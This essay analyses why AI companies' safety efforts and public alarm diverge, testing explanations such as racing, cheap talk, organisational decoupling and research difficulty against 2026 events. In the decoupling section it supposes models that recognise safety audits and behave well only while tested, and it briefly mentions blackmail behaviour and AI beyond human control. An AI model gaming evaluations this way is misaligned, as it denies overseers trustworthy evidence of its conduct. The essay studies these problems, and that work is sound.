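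Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the announced delay is the same empty talk as before. No outsider saw the original date, Anthropic decides when the work is good enough, and the company released new models on 9 November as usual. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The delay would hardly count as a sacrifice if investors welcomed it, but the rise is weak evidence that they did, because the shares were also joining a major index that day, which forces some funds to buy.

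Tech Trenches itself provides the best evidence of a real change. It reports that in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. This makes the prospectus more credible than the essay, though most people would find the essay more inspiring. METR's team inside Anthropic may also be able to see whether training has started, in which case the delay could be checked, contrary to Tech Trenches' claim. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), describes another sacrifice by Anthropic, which is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

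Calls for regulation are harder to interpret, because both sincere racers and cynical market leaders have reasons to make them. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calling Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture". He means that large companies can afford to comply while small ones can't. That is a fair worry about audits, but it applies less well to Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, since the leading companies gain most from using their models this way.

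Cheap talk can't account for everything that AI companies have done in 2026. OpenAI gave up a planned release, and Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote, in a post quoted by Tech Trenches, that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay would also fit the race model, in which a team with a longer lead can take more precautions. Not all the worries come from people with something to sell, either. According to Ya Libnan, many OpenAI and Anthropic staff think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models their companies have built, and some would like to stop training new ones.

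Private documents would test the cheap-talk explanation better than public statements do. If executives are as worried in internal emails as they are in public, and turn down profitable projects that nobody outside the company would have heard of, then that explanation is wrong.

### Decoupling

A company can also adopt safety measures that do little for safety. Sociologists have studied similar gaps in schools, hospitals and businesses for decades. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many departments and policies because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Having them makes an organisation look responsible, and this legitimacy brings in money and support. They give the example of companies setting up safety programmes once safety becomes a public issue.

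These structures often conflict with the daily work. Strictly enforcing policies and measuring the results would expose the conflict, so organisations tend to keep policy and practice apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on whether the work succeeds. As Meyer and Rowan write, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Decoupling is easier where results are hard to judge. What a school has taught, for example, is much harder to inspect than a car.

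An AI company might require a safety review before every launch but give the reviewers two days and no power to postpone anything. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes milder versions of this, based on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Their coworkers were friendly and said they wanted to help, but they put launches first. The companies rewarded measurable results, which ethics work rarely produced, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships it depended on. OpenAI's Superalignment team had similar problems.

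These interviews are suggestive but not a representative sample. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and the work concerned fairness and privacy more than alignment. They also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. That figure counts auditors for whom this happened at least once, so organisations may still have followed most recommendations.

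Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a different gap, between carrying out a policy and achieving its purpose, has become more common and more important. Ali and colleagues explain that, in Bromley and Powell's account, demands for transparency have made it embarrassing for organisations to ignore their own rules, so they follow them whether or not the rules are useful. The risk is greatest when results are hard to measure, when people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and when outside demands conflict. Alignment research at a large AI company meets the first two conditions and probably the third.

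This second gap can open even if everyone is sincere. Suppose a company promises not to release a model until it passes an audit of its behaviour. Engineers run every audit in full, retrain the models that fail and publish the scores, and managers postpone a launch because of one bad result. But the models have learned to recognise the audit and behave well only during it. The company has kept its promise and nobody has lied, yet its customers are no safer.

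Bromley and Powell write that when organisations monitor work whose connection to the goal is unclear, their internal structures tend to grow more complicated, reform tends to become endless, and resources often move away from their main purpose. AI companies' safety frameworks have grown more elaborate and changed often, but those changes could also be improvements, so they don't by themselves show that the frameworks fail.

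Even the older kind of decoupling doesn't require deceit. Meyer and Rowan consider the good faith that holds such organisations together "in no way fraudulent", because people who trust the system often work hard to make it function. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local offices responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or unintended.

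Some critics take the point about legitimacy further and argue that safety teams do harm by making AI companies look responsible. In a public dispute over whether a careers organisation should advertise jobs at these companies, one critic said that alignment work helps the companies recruit idealistic engineers and avoid stricter laws, even if the research can't keep up with capabilities. The critic compared some safety jobs to ceremonial roles and thought the companies should admit that they were racing ahead.

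Others in the dispute doubted that safety research at large companies was ceremonial. They argued that safety staff learn what happens inside the company, influence colleagues who work on capabilities, can alert the public to reckless conduct, and would already be in place if the company's priorities changed. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), which covers research on AI governance staff, gives this argument some support, noting that individuals may have considerable freedom to reshape a company's practices from within.

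Both sides may be right, because a team can improve both a product and its employer's image. Anthropic's training against blackmail shows that safety staff can change how models behave. But a team that cuts the risk by a tenth still does harm overall if its good reputation prevents a law that would have cut the risk by a fifth. Nobody has measured the effect on legislation, so neither side has shown whether safety teams do more good than harm.

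Decoupling is a less convincing explanation for the companies that have allowed inspection. Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation with empty policies to avoid evaluation, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published embarrassing results and given outsiders some access. The theory is also so flexible that almost any safety measure can be interpreted as ceremony. To count against it, evidence would have to show that bad test results regularly stop launches and that measures the companies don't control improve along with the companies' own scores.

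### Difficulty and delay

Sincere, well-organised effort may also produce little because alignment is hard. Leike's team had money, talent and the company's most advanced models, but made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks without clear right answers.

Extra resources help least when the work has to happen in sequence. Researchers can't test a fix for a failure until someone has found the failure, and may not be able to find it until a sufficiently capable model exists. If part of the work can be divided among many people and the rest must happen in order, then roughly

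years needed = years of sequential work + person-years of divisible work / number of researchers

Suppose alignment needs 6 years of sequential work and 600 person-years of divisible work. A field of 100 researchers would take 12 years. With 1,000 researchers, it would take 6.6 years, and no number of researchers could finish in less than 6. The tenfold increase in spending would cut the time needed by less than half, which could look like waste or insincerity to outsiders.

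Gan's model makes a similar assumption about safety research. Half of what companies normally learn about safety comes with time alone, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power they devote to it. If every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, they would learn only about 1.6 times as fast. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common limit on research. Gan assumed these returns rather than measuring them, but they show how a large increase in computing power for safety could achieve far less than a slower pace of research.

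Racing makes the difficulty worse by leaving less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work, so they make less progress before each new level of capability arrives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between countries would divert money and people from safety research and make it harder for the countries to cooperate on it.

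The third obstacle is a lack of test cases. Researchers can plant flaws in today's models, but they can't yet examine the flaws of a superhuman one. People therefore disagree about how much work remains, even when they agree about current results. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He reads Amodei as saying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. If Lifland is right, a six-week delay can be sincere and costly and still make little difference to the risk.

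People can blame difficulty for almost any lack of results, including one caused by too little effort. Bloomberg's rough count put safety staff at about 3% of employees at four leading companies, so slow progress may partly reflect how few people have tried. Anthropic's automated researchers improved on ten known failures within days, which suggests that progress can be fast when feedback is quick. Difficulty is still a plausible explanation for slow progress on problems without good tests. That explanation would be less convincing if a company gave one of these stalled problems several times more people and computing power and soon solved it.

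### Different objects

So far, results have been disappointing and concern has stayed high. Results can also improve while concern grows. The simplest reason is that test results describe existing models, while most of the concern is about future ones.

In their statement, for example, the employees ask for ways to slow down "automated AI development" because AI may soon do most AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control. That worry would remain even if today's models got a perfect score. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate makes the future look closer and more dangerous, but it doesn't change how well current models behave.

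Some concern is about risks that better alignment wouldn't remove. Ya Libnan quotes a memo in which Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack would need impractical amounts of computing power, but it still alarmed cryptographers. An obedient model could make that discovery as easily as a disobedient one, so better alignment scores would not have reassured them.

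Someone can be pleased with the results and still have good reason to become more worried. Suppose an engineer thinks that today's model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, down from 2% last year. She also thinks that its successor has a 20% chance, and she now expects that successor in two years, rather than the ten she expected last year.

This explanation fits Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and its most dangerous, though part of that danger came from the model's current abilities. It also fits Hubinger's view, since he is fairly satisfied with current models but fears later ones. It fits less well with the Hugging Face attack and the staff who think existing internal models are unsafe to release, because those worries are about systems that are already running.

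Concern about future systems can also become impossible to disprove if people treat every reassuring result as applying only to present systems. They can avoid this by naming in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous. If a model with those abilities then behaves well for a long time and they shift their worry to the next one, the difference between present and future systems does not explain their concern.

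### What each explanation predicts

The explanations often reinforce one another. Competition shortens the time available for work that can't be hurried. Because alignment is hard to measure, it is easier for an insincere company to express concern without acting on it, and for a sincere one to follow a procedure that doesn't help. A company can also be more cynical about one danger than another, so a single verdict on its sincerity may be too simple.

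Some evidence is therefore much more useful than the rest for telling the explanations apart. A rise in safety spending fits nearly all of them, but if a company breaks a pledge while far ahead of its rivals, competition is hard to blame. Better test scores would also fit several explanations, unless independent evaluators or real-world monitoring found no matching improvement. The table lists what we would expect to see if each explanation were the main one. It separates the two kinds of decoupling because we would expect different evidence for each.

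| Explanation | Spending | Publication | Pledges under pressure | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Safety gets more when a company is well ahead or a rule binds its rivals | Companies withhold findings that could help rivals | Companies weaken pledges when rivals are close | Best where safety also helps to sell the product |
| Cheap talk | Stays low however worried leaders sound | Mostly flattering results | Companies drop pledges once they become expensive, even with a long lead | No relation to stated concern |
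| Decoupling: policy without practice | Safety teams exist but lack computing power or authority | Many principles, little data on what staff do | The wording stays while practice departs from it | Bad results rarely stop a launch |
| Decoupling: practice that misses its goal | More goes into testing and reporting | Longer and more detailed reports | Companies keep to the letter | The company's own scores improve, but independent measures do not |
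| Difficulty and delay | Rises well before results appear | Partial results and admitted failures | Companies keep promises of effort but miss deadlines for solutions | Fast progress where feedback is quick, little elsewhere |
| Different objects | Shifts towards risks from future systems | Good news about current models beside warnings about later ones | Companies tighten pledges as dangerous abilities approach | Improve while concern grows |
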